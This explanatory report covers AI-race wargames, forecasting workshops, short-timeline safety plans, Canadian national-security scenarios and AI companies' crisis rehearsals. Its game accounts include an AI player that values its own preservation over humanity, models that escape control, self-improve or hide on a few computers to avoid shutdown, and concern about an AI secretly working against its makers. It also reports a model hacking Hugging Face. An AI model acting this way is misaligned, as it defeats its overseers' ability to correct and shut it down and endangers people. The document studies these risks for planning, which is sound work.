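In 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), took part in a three-person role play in Oxford about the future of AI. The role play "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, and Avin developed the idea into a game. In early versions, players could attempt anything, and a facilitator decided the outcome. One three-player game ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a mostly contented public receiving a universal basic income, and a newly built AGI that insiders were between 25% and 75% confident was safe.

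Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, report that games as free as this covered many futures but made patterns hard to identify. The results also depended heavily on the facilitator's own picture of the world. The designers therefore wrote rules. Four teams play two countries and two technology companies. In the 2020 version these were the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent, with two players each. A round has three steps:

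1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, such as a new tax or an act of espionage. It also divides its limited supply of AI researchers among projects. No team knows what the others have chosen.
3. The facilitator works out the results of all these choices together and describes the new state of the world.

The limit of two actions forces teams to leave things undone. A government that uses both on China has none left for unemployment.

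AI advances along a "technology tree", a chart in which progress on earlier technologies unlocks later ones. In the 2020 version, teams roll one die for each unit of research talent they put into a project, so a bigger effort is more likely to succeed but can still fail. They can also do research in secret. The game tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. The 2020 version added a "world chaos" score for harmful side effects of AI, one of which is that excitement about AI may distract governments from problems such as climate change.

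A game takes about four hours with 4 to 12 players. Each round covers two years, and games often span 10 to 14 years. Players can see the long-run consequences of their decisions, but the rounds are too long to represent response times of days or weeks.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour into the game, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator ruled that this made China more likely to invade Taiwan, which has the most advanced chip factories. As the teams got close to human-level AI, none of them spent anything on safety research. When the game reached 2027, one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity with nanotechnology.

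### What the facilitators took from 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours, or about four and a half hours per game. Several patterns recurred. Racing made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Companies and governments struggled to align their interests. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of AI development.

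Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) adds that players who think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. RAND's Two Moonshots exercise could not have produced this result, because nobody played a country that was losing the race and had to decide whether to accept that. A government that expects a capability jump to give it a lasting lead should also plan for what its rivals might do before it can use that lead.

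The evidence for these patterns is thin, because they come from what the game's three senior facilitators remembered and thought important. A specialist in eliciting expert judgement asked them what policymakers need to know, which storylines recurred, and how running the game had changed their own views. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left their evaluations of participants for later publications, so this study can't show whether players learned anything or made better decisions afterwards.

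Facilitators also decide what the players' actions lead to. A facilitator who believes that races end badly will tend to rule that way, so even accurate memories of how the games ended can reflect that belief. Running 43 games averages out the luck of the dice, but not a belief that the same people brought to every game.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they designed Intelligence Rising mainly for teaching, and that tabletop games often simplify situations that only a full-scale wargame could simulate faithfully. Supply-chain disruptions and cyberattacks often come up in Intelligence Rising, but the game has no room to explore them in detail. One of its stated purposes is to make transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible. Gruetzemacher, who moderated the Paris game, told TIME that players should leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically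 wrong", but a game can give players that sense even if it is wrong about the speed.

Some evidence suggests that role play can predict real decisions. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to forecast decisions in conflicts. Both experts and novices did badly when they only imagined themselves in another person's position, but groups who acted out the conflict together did much better. The researchers could check those forecasts against what the real parties had decided. In a race to AGI, one of the main actors would be an AI, and nobody can yet check forecasts about such a race against real decisions.

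### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems speed up AI research so much that they far surpass people by the end of 2027. The group thought 2027 was the single most likely year for this, though its median dates were somewhat later. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises to write the scenario.

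The scenario in turn supplies the exercise's starting point, April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, China has stolen the model's parameters and is running its own copy, and research is accelerating on both sides. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the exercise starts there because it is the last point in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, major governments would consider extreme moves. Because the games and the scenario have shaped each other, a run that ends much like *AI 2027* is not independent support for the scenario.

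The exercise normally takes four hours with 8 to 14 people. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, joined 11 others for a five-hour session. Goldman (2025), in *Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it's time to start gaming out AI's future*, lists the characters, who included the US president and chief of staff, other parts of the American government, China's government and AI companies, Taiwan, NATO, the leading Western AI company and its rivals, safety researchers inside and outside the companies, the press and public, and the AI systems themselves.

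In the game Adler describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, each half-hour round represented a few months. AI abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, and a facilitator from that project guided the game. When it was unclear what would happen, the group sometimes rolled a pair of dice. Dice also determined the AI's values, because the organisers believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. Adler played the AI, and the roll produced a character that wasn't evil but would choose its own preservation over the good of humanity.

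Adler was surprised that the biggest power struggle might be among AI systems rather than between AI and people, and concluded that people need to monitor the messages AI agents send each other. This rivalry arose partly because the organisers had added a second player to act as a rogue AI in the hands of the Chinese government, but the advice is still reasonable. Adler compares it to how security teams handle insider threats, by limiting the damage any employee could do instead of trusting everyone to be loyal. A company could justify such monitoring without accepting the rest of the scenario.

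Adler also notes that a human player cannot think of everything a superintelligence would. Someone therefore has to judge how well a plan would work if a far more capable mind carried it out, and written rules can't determine the answer. The AI Futures Project reports that most runs end with superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some runs but not others. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war.

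### How the rules can settle the outcome

A small change to a dice rule can change whether caution looks sensible. Suppose a team in a game like Intelligence Rising has six units of research talent, rolls one die for each unit it assigns to capability, and needs at least one six for a breakthrough. If it assigns all six units to capability, its chance in each round is 1 − (5/6)⁶, or 67%. If it moves half of them to safety research, the chance falls to 42%. The table compares this rule with a more generous one, under which a five also counts. Both rules are invented, and each round lasts two years.

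| A breakthrough needs | All six dice on capability | Three dice on capability | Average delay from doing safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one six | 67% per round, 3.0 years on average | 42% per round, 4.7 years on average | 21 months |
| At least one five or six | 91% per round, 2.2 years on average | 70% per round, 2.8 years on average | 8 months |

Players under the first rule would probably neglect safety more often, and a facilitator might report that competition makes people reckless. That may well be true, but the designer's choice of rule would determine the size of the effect. TIME makes the same criticism of Intelligence Rising's broader assumptions. The game's designers think very powerful AI will probably arrive within a few years and be dangerous, and they built this into the rules. If they are wrong, the game's endings have little to do with reality.

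The AI's goals raise a similar problem. If two thirds of the possible dice rolls produce a misaligned AI (one with goals its makers did not intend), about two thirds of games will have one, so counting those games would only recover the odds the designers set. How players respond to a misaligned AI could still be informative.

One participant played two AI Futures games with opposite results. In the first, the American government was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than people expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent country, and it considered both the risk of human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other human players behaved as people expect their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

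The participant attributed this to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence over other countries. If it offered a pause, China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, because otherwise it would lose the race. Even trading partners such as Brazil were afraid to back a Chinese counterproposal. When China wanted the pause, it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't mind the risk of an AI takeover.

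Analysts can check this reasoning without relying on who won the games, by looking at how much computing power each country controls and asking what China could offer or threaten. The two results add little evidence because each comes from a single run, and the AI player's goals, which are drawn anew each time, could have differed between them. Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more aggressively. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to build a coalition. China might have won if the game had started two years earlier.

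The games also can't show how likely either government is to behave this way. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario, *AI 2040*, in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman notes that the scenario's authors individually give the plan only a 3–15% chance of happening, and objects that nobody can stress-test a policy by assuming the political change it depends on.

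The same objection applies to the game in which the American government led the pause. The plan worked, but the game assumed an unusually cautious and competent president. Success under such favourable assumptions is weak evidence for a plan. These games are more useful for ruling plans out, because planners have good reason to drop a plan that fails even then.

The result of a game sometimes depends on an assumption that appears only at the end. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a game in which the players, including well-known AI thinkers and former senior officials, shut down a rogue AI by unplugging servers around the world. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed, without playing out the final contest, that they had lost because the AI would probably find a way to outmanoeuvre everyone.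 A group that thought an AI with so little computing power was manageable could have made the same moves and concluded that it had won.

### Animal advocates try their usual tactics

An organisation can also adapt a long game to test its own plans. Sentient Futures, which works on the future welfare of animals and other sentient beings, ran the AI Futures exercise once unchanged and then rewrote it. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played a revised version in Warsaw, with four rounds in three hours. According to Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame*, they took the roles of governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, advocates, funders and the media.

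The story began in January 2029, with China introducing an AI-run system for raising caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. The advocates responded with methods they knew. They launched huge campaigns in several African regions, but these had little effect on consumers because the chicken was cheap and easy to get. They also attempted an undercover investigation in China, but it failed. Vegan employees at a major AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and the strike worked briefly. After the second round, American companies announced AGI, the strikers became replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them.

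Some things did help. Staff at AI companies who cared about animals became extremely rich and gave hundreds of millions of dollars to the movement because funders had built relationships with them early. A coalition between welfare and rights groups became essential when major funders paused some grants and several groups lost their tax-exempt status. Meanwhile, governments that feared war and food shortages put cheap food ahead of animal welfare.

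One player concluded that normal campaigning "didn't have time to play out". The time limit made some of this inevitable, since a campaign that needs ten years to change public opinion cannot succeed in a game of only a few rounds. Another player said the animal groups were "woefully underprepared" and doubted that any of them had worked out a strategy beforehand, so the game mostly tested improvisation. Every run ended with escalation between the United States and China, but all the runs were based on the same exercise. Sentient Futures presents the results as a starting point for exploring strategies, and would make players spend more of their actions on animals next time.

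Even so, the advocates left with specific questions that a charity can ask now, whether or not it believes AGI will arrive in 2029. It can ask how it would operate if it lost its tax-exempt status, how it would spend a sudden donation ten times its annual budget, and which campaigns depend on employees whom an AI could replace.

### What the extra hours buy

The main advantage of a long game is that players have to deal with one another's reactions. In the game with the cautious Chinese government, conventional missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan more important. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power and Taiwan's factories add 2 a month (the numbers are invented). If missiles destroy 80 units, Taiwan's monthly output rises from 2% of the world's stock to 10%, which increases the reward for seizing or bombing its factories.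 In a two-hour meeting, an adviser might recommend the missile strike, and the meeting might end before anyone noticed this effect.

How realistic such reactions are depends on how well the players know the other side. Someone who plays China's president is making a personal guess about what Beijing would do. Governments can do better by bringing in people who study the other country full time. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that officials from defence, intelligence and other agencies met in the White House Situation Room to plan for AGI, in a process that began in 2022. They played out a race between the United States and China to see how it might unfold. The details are classified, so outside planners can't learn from them.

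A five-hour game with 12 people uses 60 player-hours, more than twice as many as a typical RAND run. Those hours would be enough for two separate RAND groups to face the same crisis, which might reveal more about how much the answers depend on who is in the room. One person who had played an AI Futures game of over six hours and a different game of an hour and a half felt they had learned about the same amount from each. Organisers could test this single impression by randomly assigning people to one game or the other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that full-scale wargames can last more than a week and take months or even over a year to plan.

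The same player was frustrated that the results of creative strategies depended on a game master's rushed decisions. A bad ruling does more damage in a long game than in a two-hour discussion with a fixed script, because every later round builds on it. An early mistake about whether sanctions work, for example, can decide the ending.

Military wargames often reduce this problem with a "white cell", a separate group that judges the moves. It would be easier to have two facilitators rule on important moves independently and write down where they differ. Intelligence Rising already includes a debrief in which players record their disagreements with the facilitator's rulings. If organisers published these disagreements alongside the endings, readers could tell which results depended on one person's judgement.

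## Workshops that plan for early arrival of advanced AI

In workshops without role-play, participants write down what they expect to happen, or what they would do about it, and the others question it. There are no moves for a facilitator to rule on, so a ruling can't decide the outcome as it can in a long game. These workshops produce forecasts and plans that anyone can check later. However, nobody plays the opponent, so a plan's flaws may not show until a real rival reacts to it.

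### A future in five stages

In 2024 Eli Lifland, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Charlie Griffin ran a scenario forecasting workshop with three sessions:

1. Each participant wrote a story in five stages, leading from the present to superintelligence.
2. In groups of three, participants read one another's stories and asked what they would forecast if they had watched a story come true up to a given stage. They gave a new median date for superintelligence, and new probabilities that humanity would lose power over its future and that things would go well.
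3. The groups discussed and revised their stories, and the organisers asked for feedback.

The second session shows where people disagree. Suppose a participant expects superintelligence in 2045 and reads a colleague's story in which it arrives in 2030. If stage one of the story happened, the participant would change the forecast to 2044. Stage two would move it to 2042, and stage three, in which AI does most AI research, would move it to 2032. Most of their disagreement is about whether stage three will happen, so they can discuss what the first signs of that stage would be instead of arguing about 2030.

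Taking the stages one at a time also helps with a weakness of stories, which is that each added detail makes them more convincing but less likely. If each of five stages has a 60% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance of 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

Nearly all of the 23 people who answered the feedback survey called the workshop a good use of their time, but that is weak evidence that their forecasts improved. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion, and the organisers thought a version with much more writing might work better. Lifland thought the workshop mostly got people to do something they had already been meaning to do.

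A later version for a student group dropped the probabilities and added numerical forecasts for seven tests of AI ability, to be scored at the end of January 2025. In hindsight, its organisers would have used about three tests or allowed much more time. Numerical forecasts are worth the effort because it is hard to judge whether a story was right or wrong.

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI) ran a workshop made up mainly of such questions. It had around 20 participants, but on average only five or six answered each question, and the organisers warned against treating the forecasts as authoritative.

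Planners can use the same kind of writing to test a policy. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone with a policy for AGI should try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and predicts that many proposals will run into difficulties. But the writer decides what happens in the story, as a facilitator does in a game, so the test would be harder if a critic of the policy wrote the story.

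### Plans for AGI by 2027

In December 2024, Nikola Jurkovic reported on workshops in which about 50 participants considered what to do if AGI was three years away. That would have meant AGI arriving at the end of 2027, which is still a year away.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, considered a similar date in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). Hobbhahn imagined an AI company saying that it expected to build AGI by 2027 and would follow any plan that didn't delay it by more than three months, and complained that nobody had published a sufficiently detailed one. Hobbhahn thought even people who expected slower progress should give such a timeline at least a 10% chance, and that this was enough to require a plan.

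The post included a year-by-year forecast, and two of its years are now nearly over.

| Year | Hobbhahn's forecast in January 2025 | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AI reliably does machine-learning engineering tasks that take people two to four hours | Somewhat late. METR's record for software tasks, at 80% success, did not pass two hours until spring 2026 |
| 2026 | AI reliably does eight-hour tasks and sometimes produces high-quality new research | Close on task length. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though "often" is weaker than "reliably" |
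| 2027 | AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company | Still open |

Hobbhahn also thought the 2027 milestone could come as early as the end of 2025, which it didn't. But the main forecast has held up well enough that planners can't dismiss its next prediction. In the October 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic calls it plausible that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams "as soon as early 2027".

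Hobbhahn named two minimum conditions for avoiding catastrophe. The company must prevent anyone from stealing the model's parameters, and the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be secretly working against its makers. Hobbhahn offered a rough plan for meeting these conditions and criticised it in the same post. One criticism was that a company that refuses to pause for more than three months might also refuse the other sacrifices the plan requires. Hobbhahn thought each part of the plan could fill a 50-page report.

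One reply pointed out that the plan assumed governments would not react in time. A plan centred on governments would include demonstrating dangerous AI abilities to officials, preparing for emergencies, and deciding what trailing companies should do if one company gets far ahead. Hobbhahn welcomed the idea and asked for someone to write it up.

Several longer answers followed. Josh Clymer's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, published the same month, is a "rough-and-ready playbook" for an invented company called Magma, whose only aim is to minimise the risk of a takeover by AI or by people using it. Real companies also have investors and customers, so the playbook is more useful as a standard for judging them than as a forecast of what they will do. In July 2025 Manifund's *Contest for better short timeline AGI safety plans* took up Hobbhahn's suggestion of a prize, seeking funding for a competition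 with $15,000 to $100,000 in prizes. Its organiser wanted entries to include timelines, estimated costs and likely points of failure.

The companies' own plans were still fairly general in 2025. According to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards if they found any. These promises cover what the companies would do after a test, but Hobbhahn wanted to know what work they would finish beforehand.

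The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February came closer by introducing the roadmap, a public list of dated goals. Anthropic also publishes what became of them. It postponed the first phase of an ambitious security research project from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on more basic security first, and in October it judged that it had broadly achieved the substance of that phase. It met another goal early and retired a third. Outsiders can't check everything, because Anthropic withholds parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers.

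thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the roadmap contains public goals and no commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* hoped other companies would publish roadmaps too, but worried that they would use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their promises. A company can abandon a goal more easily than a commitment. Still, a record of missed and moved dates tells outsiders more than a firm promise with no date.

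Anthropic plans to publish proposals by 15 January 2027 for how governments could influence the pace of AI development, or else explain why it has decided not to. It considers automated research plausible in early 2027. If both happen on schedule, governments will have little or no time to carry out the proposals before they are needed.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the most detailed of the later plans, gives governments the leading role. *Additional research for Plan A* lists American domestic governance among the parts its writers are especially unsure about, because it is further outside their expertise. Political scientists and former officials might therefore contribute more to the next draft than another AI forecaster would.

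### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

Canada's government had recognised that a jump was possible before any of these plans appeared. In its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023), the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, warned of unexpected leaps in capability that would lead to "moments of strategic surprise". On 26 March 2025, the office held a full-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry took part.

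*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how CIGI built the scenarios. CIGI combined five possible rates of progress, two levels of human control over AI and three patterns of competition to get 30 futures for 2030, then kept five of them.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Barely better than in 2026, but in much wider use | Misuse by criminals and terrorists |
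| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many computer tasks, but short of AGI | Economic upheaval, and people gradually losing their role in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences under human control | War between their owners |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence under human control | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence that nobody controls | Human extinction |

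CIGI favoured extreme futures because governments neglect them, and three of its five scenarios contain superintelligence. It considered human-controlled superintelligence very unlikely by 2030 but included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. CIGI also assumed that people could mostly control any AI weaker than AGI. RAND's Robot Insurgency, in which fairly ordinary AI agents escape control, therefore fits none of the five scenarios and would fall between the second and the last.

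Participants who discussed the stall scenario concluded that the spread of existing AI would be enough to transform national security. Even a government that expects no capability jump would therefore need to prepare. In the rogue scenario, participants thought events would move much faster than decision-makers could, so they focused mainly on preventing it through international agreements.

The discussion of a superintelligence controlled by China was much weaker. Participants named no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". They regarded the United States as an ally whose values would limit the danger. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested hoping to stay on good terms with the United States. Canadian officials can't build a plan on that hope. Assigning a participant to argue for a different view might have made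 the discussion more useful.

In the workshop's closing session, participants asked for a government office for advanced AI, protection for whistleblowers, and international monitoring of AI capabilities. They also said policymaking had to move faster. They wanted measurable milestones, with a response attached to each, but the published recommendations don't include any. The workshop report came out in 2026.

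Cass-Beggs and da Mota mainly recommend that governments start preparing for the whole range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. They argue that even a 5% chance would make it irresponsible to have no plan. They call the cost of acting now "relatively modest" but do not estimate it. By the cost calculation in section 1, a 5% chance justifies only some measures.

Their "no regrets" actions include protecting computer systems from attack, reporting AI incidents, agreeing on emergency procedures with other countries, and keeping copies of essential knowledge in case the internet has to be shut down. They also list "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one scenario. These include citizen defence brigades and an agreement that could halt the development of superintelligence.

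Governments would normally carry out the no-regrets actions and only prepare the bets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it may be necessary to implement both as soon as possible, but this can't work for the whole list because some of the bets conflict. For a stall, they want governments to speed up AI adoption by removing regulatory obstacles, while for the next scenario they want international limits on adoption if it goes too far. A government can remove the obstacles while drafting the limits, but that is the normal approach of only preparing a bet.

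### Working backward from June 2028

A plan gives each measure a date and someone to carry it out. Planners can set the dates by backcasting, which means working backward from the outcome they want. In an invented example, a foreign company's AI begins doing nearly all of the company's research in spring 2028. By June, criminals are using an open-weight model with new hacking abilities against Canadian hospitals and banks. The planners want hospitals to stay open and ministers to issue their first orders within a day.

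The planners subtract each task's duration from its deadline. The tasks resemble measures that the Ottawa participants or Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggested, but the deadlines and durations are invented.

| Task | Ready by | Time needed | Start by | How much can planners do in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make offline copies of hospital and bank records, and practise restoring them | May 2028 | 12 months | May 2027 | Doable now |
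| Hire and train a team to test new AI models | March 2028 | 18 months | September 2026 | Doable now, but three months late |
| Agree with the main foreign developers and their governments on early warnings | December 2027 | 12 months | December 2026 | Preparable only in part, because the others have to sign |
| Set a threshold at which ministers must meet | March 2028 | 3 months | December 2027 | Preparable only in part, because today's tests may be too easy by then |
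| Draft orders for disconnecting computer systems | April 2028 | 4 months | December 2027 | Preparable only in part. Lawyers can settle who has the authority, but the list of systems will change |
| Choose which systems to disconnect | June 2028 | Hours | When the attack begins | Depends on what the model can do and what it has already reached |
| Tell the public who is responsible | June 2028 | Days or weeks | When the attack begins | Depends on evidence that does not exist yet |

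The table shows that the testing team is already three months late, while the threshold and the draft orders can wait a year. Someone who planned forward from today would probably start with the threshold and the orders, because they are cheap and a few officials can write them. The government could make up the three months by borrowing testers from a university or an allied country. It also has to open talks on early warnings this month, although it can't be sure of finishing them.

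The order of the tasks changes if the attack comes a year earlier, in June 2027. Every task then has to start a year earlier, and only the threshold and the draft orders can still be ready in time. A government that takes both dates seriously should write those two documents now, begin the longer tasks at the same time, and revise the threshold before 2028.

Planners cannot complete the last two rows in advance, but they can decide who will make those choices and what information that person will need. Choosing which systems to disconnect might require an up-to-date map of which hospitals share a network, and whoever decides on the public statement might need a rule about how certain investigators must be before a minister names a culprit.

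### If progress is slower

The main objection to planning for the fast case is that it wastes effort if AI improves slowly. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, listed several reasons for doubt when it considered setting up a group to analyse AI scenarios. People who could run the group well might do more good working directly on AI policy. Asking governments for crisis plans could distract them from more important requests. Playbooks might be of little use because crises and the right responses to them are too hard to predict. Rethink Priorities was still moderately in favour, and estimated that two people could analyse one scenario in a month for about $16,000 in salaries. At that price, the time of scarce experts is a bigger concern than the money.

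In the June 2028 example, most of the work that might be wasted is in the small tasks. If no attack comes until 2040, the threshold and the draft orders will be out of date, but they took only a few months of office work. The record copies and the testing team are no-regret measures that will have been useful in the meantime. One Ottawa participant compared such preparation to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams and deliveries.

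The comparison fails for some of the bets. If change is slow, international limits on AI adoption would deprive the world of useful technology, and citizen brigades trained to resist a superintelligence would serve little purpose. The objection is strong against measures like these, and governments should do no more than draft them until there is more evidence that the fast case is happening.

Waiting is also risky. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that if AI causes serious disruption, a political backlash may produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Preparation gives politicians better measures to adopt. This argument applies even if the disruption comes from the slow spread of existing AI, as in the Ottawa stall scenario.

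Smaller countries face a version of the objection unrelated to speed, which is that planning for AGI may look like someone else's job if they are unlikely to build it. Canada will probably not build AGI, and the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), in a paper on Canadian policy, says this is a reason to plan for it. The June 2028 example supports that view, since the company is foreign and the hospitals are Canadian.

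Planning for a date that proves too early can waste effort and damage the planners' credibility, which is harder to repair. The date at which superintelligence arrives without government intervention moved from 2027 in *AI 2027* to 2030 in *AI 2040*. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits *AI 2027* with foreseeing the rise of coding agents in early 2026. But an official who persuaded a minister to spend money because of the 2027 date may find it difficult to persuade the minister again with a new date.

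Planners can protect themselves by presenting several futures, including a slow one. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends testing strategies against several futures. *Foresight on AI* (2026), from the government foresight office Policy Horizons Canada, offers four scenarios and says they are not predictions. But readers tend to drop such qualifications. Cass-Beggs and da Mota asked governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including the possibility of AGI within five years. The Network for Strategic Analysis's summary of the exercise omits the rest of that range and reports the conclusion that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years.

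A safer plan includes the conditions for slowing down. The June 2028 planners could agree to review their dates every six months. They could also agree to push the remaining deadlines back by a year if, by December 2027, AI still needs close human supervision to complete a week-long research project. A minister who approved the plan would know from the start that a delay was possible and what evidence would justify it.

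## Rehearsing the political aftermath of an AI disaster

The planners in the June 2028 example wanted to keep hospitals open during an attack. AI companies have also been rehearsing how voters and politicians might react after one. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, published by Axios on 9 October, Curi (2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios in which a catastrophe turned the public and Congress against AI.

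### What the companies rehearsed

The executives expect the catastrophe to be a cyberattack, most likely one that cuts people off from financial services or the internet, or even from power and water. It could start with a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's test environment, or with someone finding an unexpected use for a model that is already available. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event in the next six to 12 months, which means by October 2027 at the latest. They gave no probability and didn't define "major", so this forecast will be hard to score.

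The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November midterm elections and move fast to shut down AI. They expected a shutdown to be difficult because many members of Congress know little about the technology, the economy depends heavily on building AI infrastructure, and people have already downloaded open-weight models that could cause harm.

According to Curi, executives believe regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the laws politicians will turn to after a disaster, so the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Both companies had already begun doing this. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that in April they briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models' hacking abilities.

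In an earlier, more practical rehearsal in June 2024, federal officials, AI companies and cybersecurity firms simulated a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Participants concluded that such an attack needs a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

Much less is known about the 2026 exercises. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that teams discuss a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable", but did not mention a public revolt. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi's report contains no dates, scenario texts or results, and neither company appears to have published an after-action report. Outsiders can't tell whether the executives spent an afternoon or several months on the exercises, or whether any company changed a product because of them.

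### The "February 2020" checklist

A memo written for an event in early 2026, and later posted online, argues that everyone in AI policy should be ready for a "February 2020" moment, when AI suddenly becomes the most important issue in the world, as COVID-19 did in early 2020. The author argues that policymakers have no time to think in such a crisis, so they use the plans and habits they already have. Many people in the field expect a crisis to open the way for their policies. When the author asked some of them what they would do, they said roughly that they would fly to Washington and talk to everyone they knew.

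One proposal is for every AI organisation to choose the one to three crises it considers most likely, write a detailed playbook of specific tasks for them, and update it twice a year. The organisation should then work backwards from the playbook ("backcasting") to find what it needs to do beforehand. For example, if one of the tasks is to call the staff of a congressional committee, someone should get to know them now.

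A false alarm would damage the credibility of the whole field. The author expects fear of this to make people open their playbooks too late. An organisation could partly avoid the problem by listing private tasks separately from public ones. Private tasks such as checking the facts and cancelling staff travel do little harm if the crisis turns out to be minor, so people can start them early.

The memo draws its evidence from three crises, including the attacks of 11 September 2001. After those attacks, the US government turned earlier reports on intelligence and law enforcement into law, which the author tentatively calls good. It also chose Iraq as an enemy because of past history, which the author calls bad. Iraq had not carried out the attacks, and the invasion came 18 months later, so officials had time to think but still used the old plan. The case supports the author's claim that governments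 use whatever is ready, but undermines the claim that an imperfect plan is better than none.

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US central bank during the 2008 financial crisis, had spent years studying financial panics and the Great Depression. He worked with Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who had long experience of markets and policy. This is good evidence for the value of expertise, but the memo's author doesn't point to a playbook that any of them followed. One reader of the memo objected that economists had called for a much bigger stimulus at the time and politicians didn't adopt it, so having a policy ready was not enough.

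For COVID-19, the author says that Anthony Fauci drew on 30 years of experience and relationships in fighting epidemics, and declines to judge how well this went. The wider response is a poor advertisement for plans on paper. The World Health Organization had an emergency committee and a preparedness and response plan, but it couldn't enforce anything, and governments went their own ways. (The next section covers the exercises that came before the pandemic.)

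These cases support relying on experienced people with authority more than they support relying on a checklist. They are also crises in which governments took dramatic action, and a fairer sample would include disasters after which prepared plans were never used.

The checklist has had one small trial, in July 2026, when an OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The memo's author reports that some people found planning inspired by the memo very helpful in responding, but doesn't say what they did.

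### Using what already exists

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, that the United States and China are unlikely to agree on binding AI rules until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. But they say crises mostly speed up the use of existing laws, forums and emergency procedures, and "rarely create them from scratch".

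During the 2008 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to lend money and guarantee banks, and all the major economies were in trouble at once. During COVID-19, by contrast, governments argued about where the virus came from and whom to blame, and the World Health Organization was too weak to coordinate them.

The third crisis is closest to what the AI companies imagine. In May 2017, a malicious program called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to unlock them. It hit over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but people trusted its technical knowledge, so it could coordinate the response. Britain then reformed how it handles such emergencies, but little changed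 internationally because no international body had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

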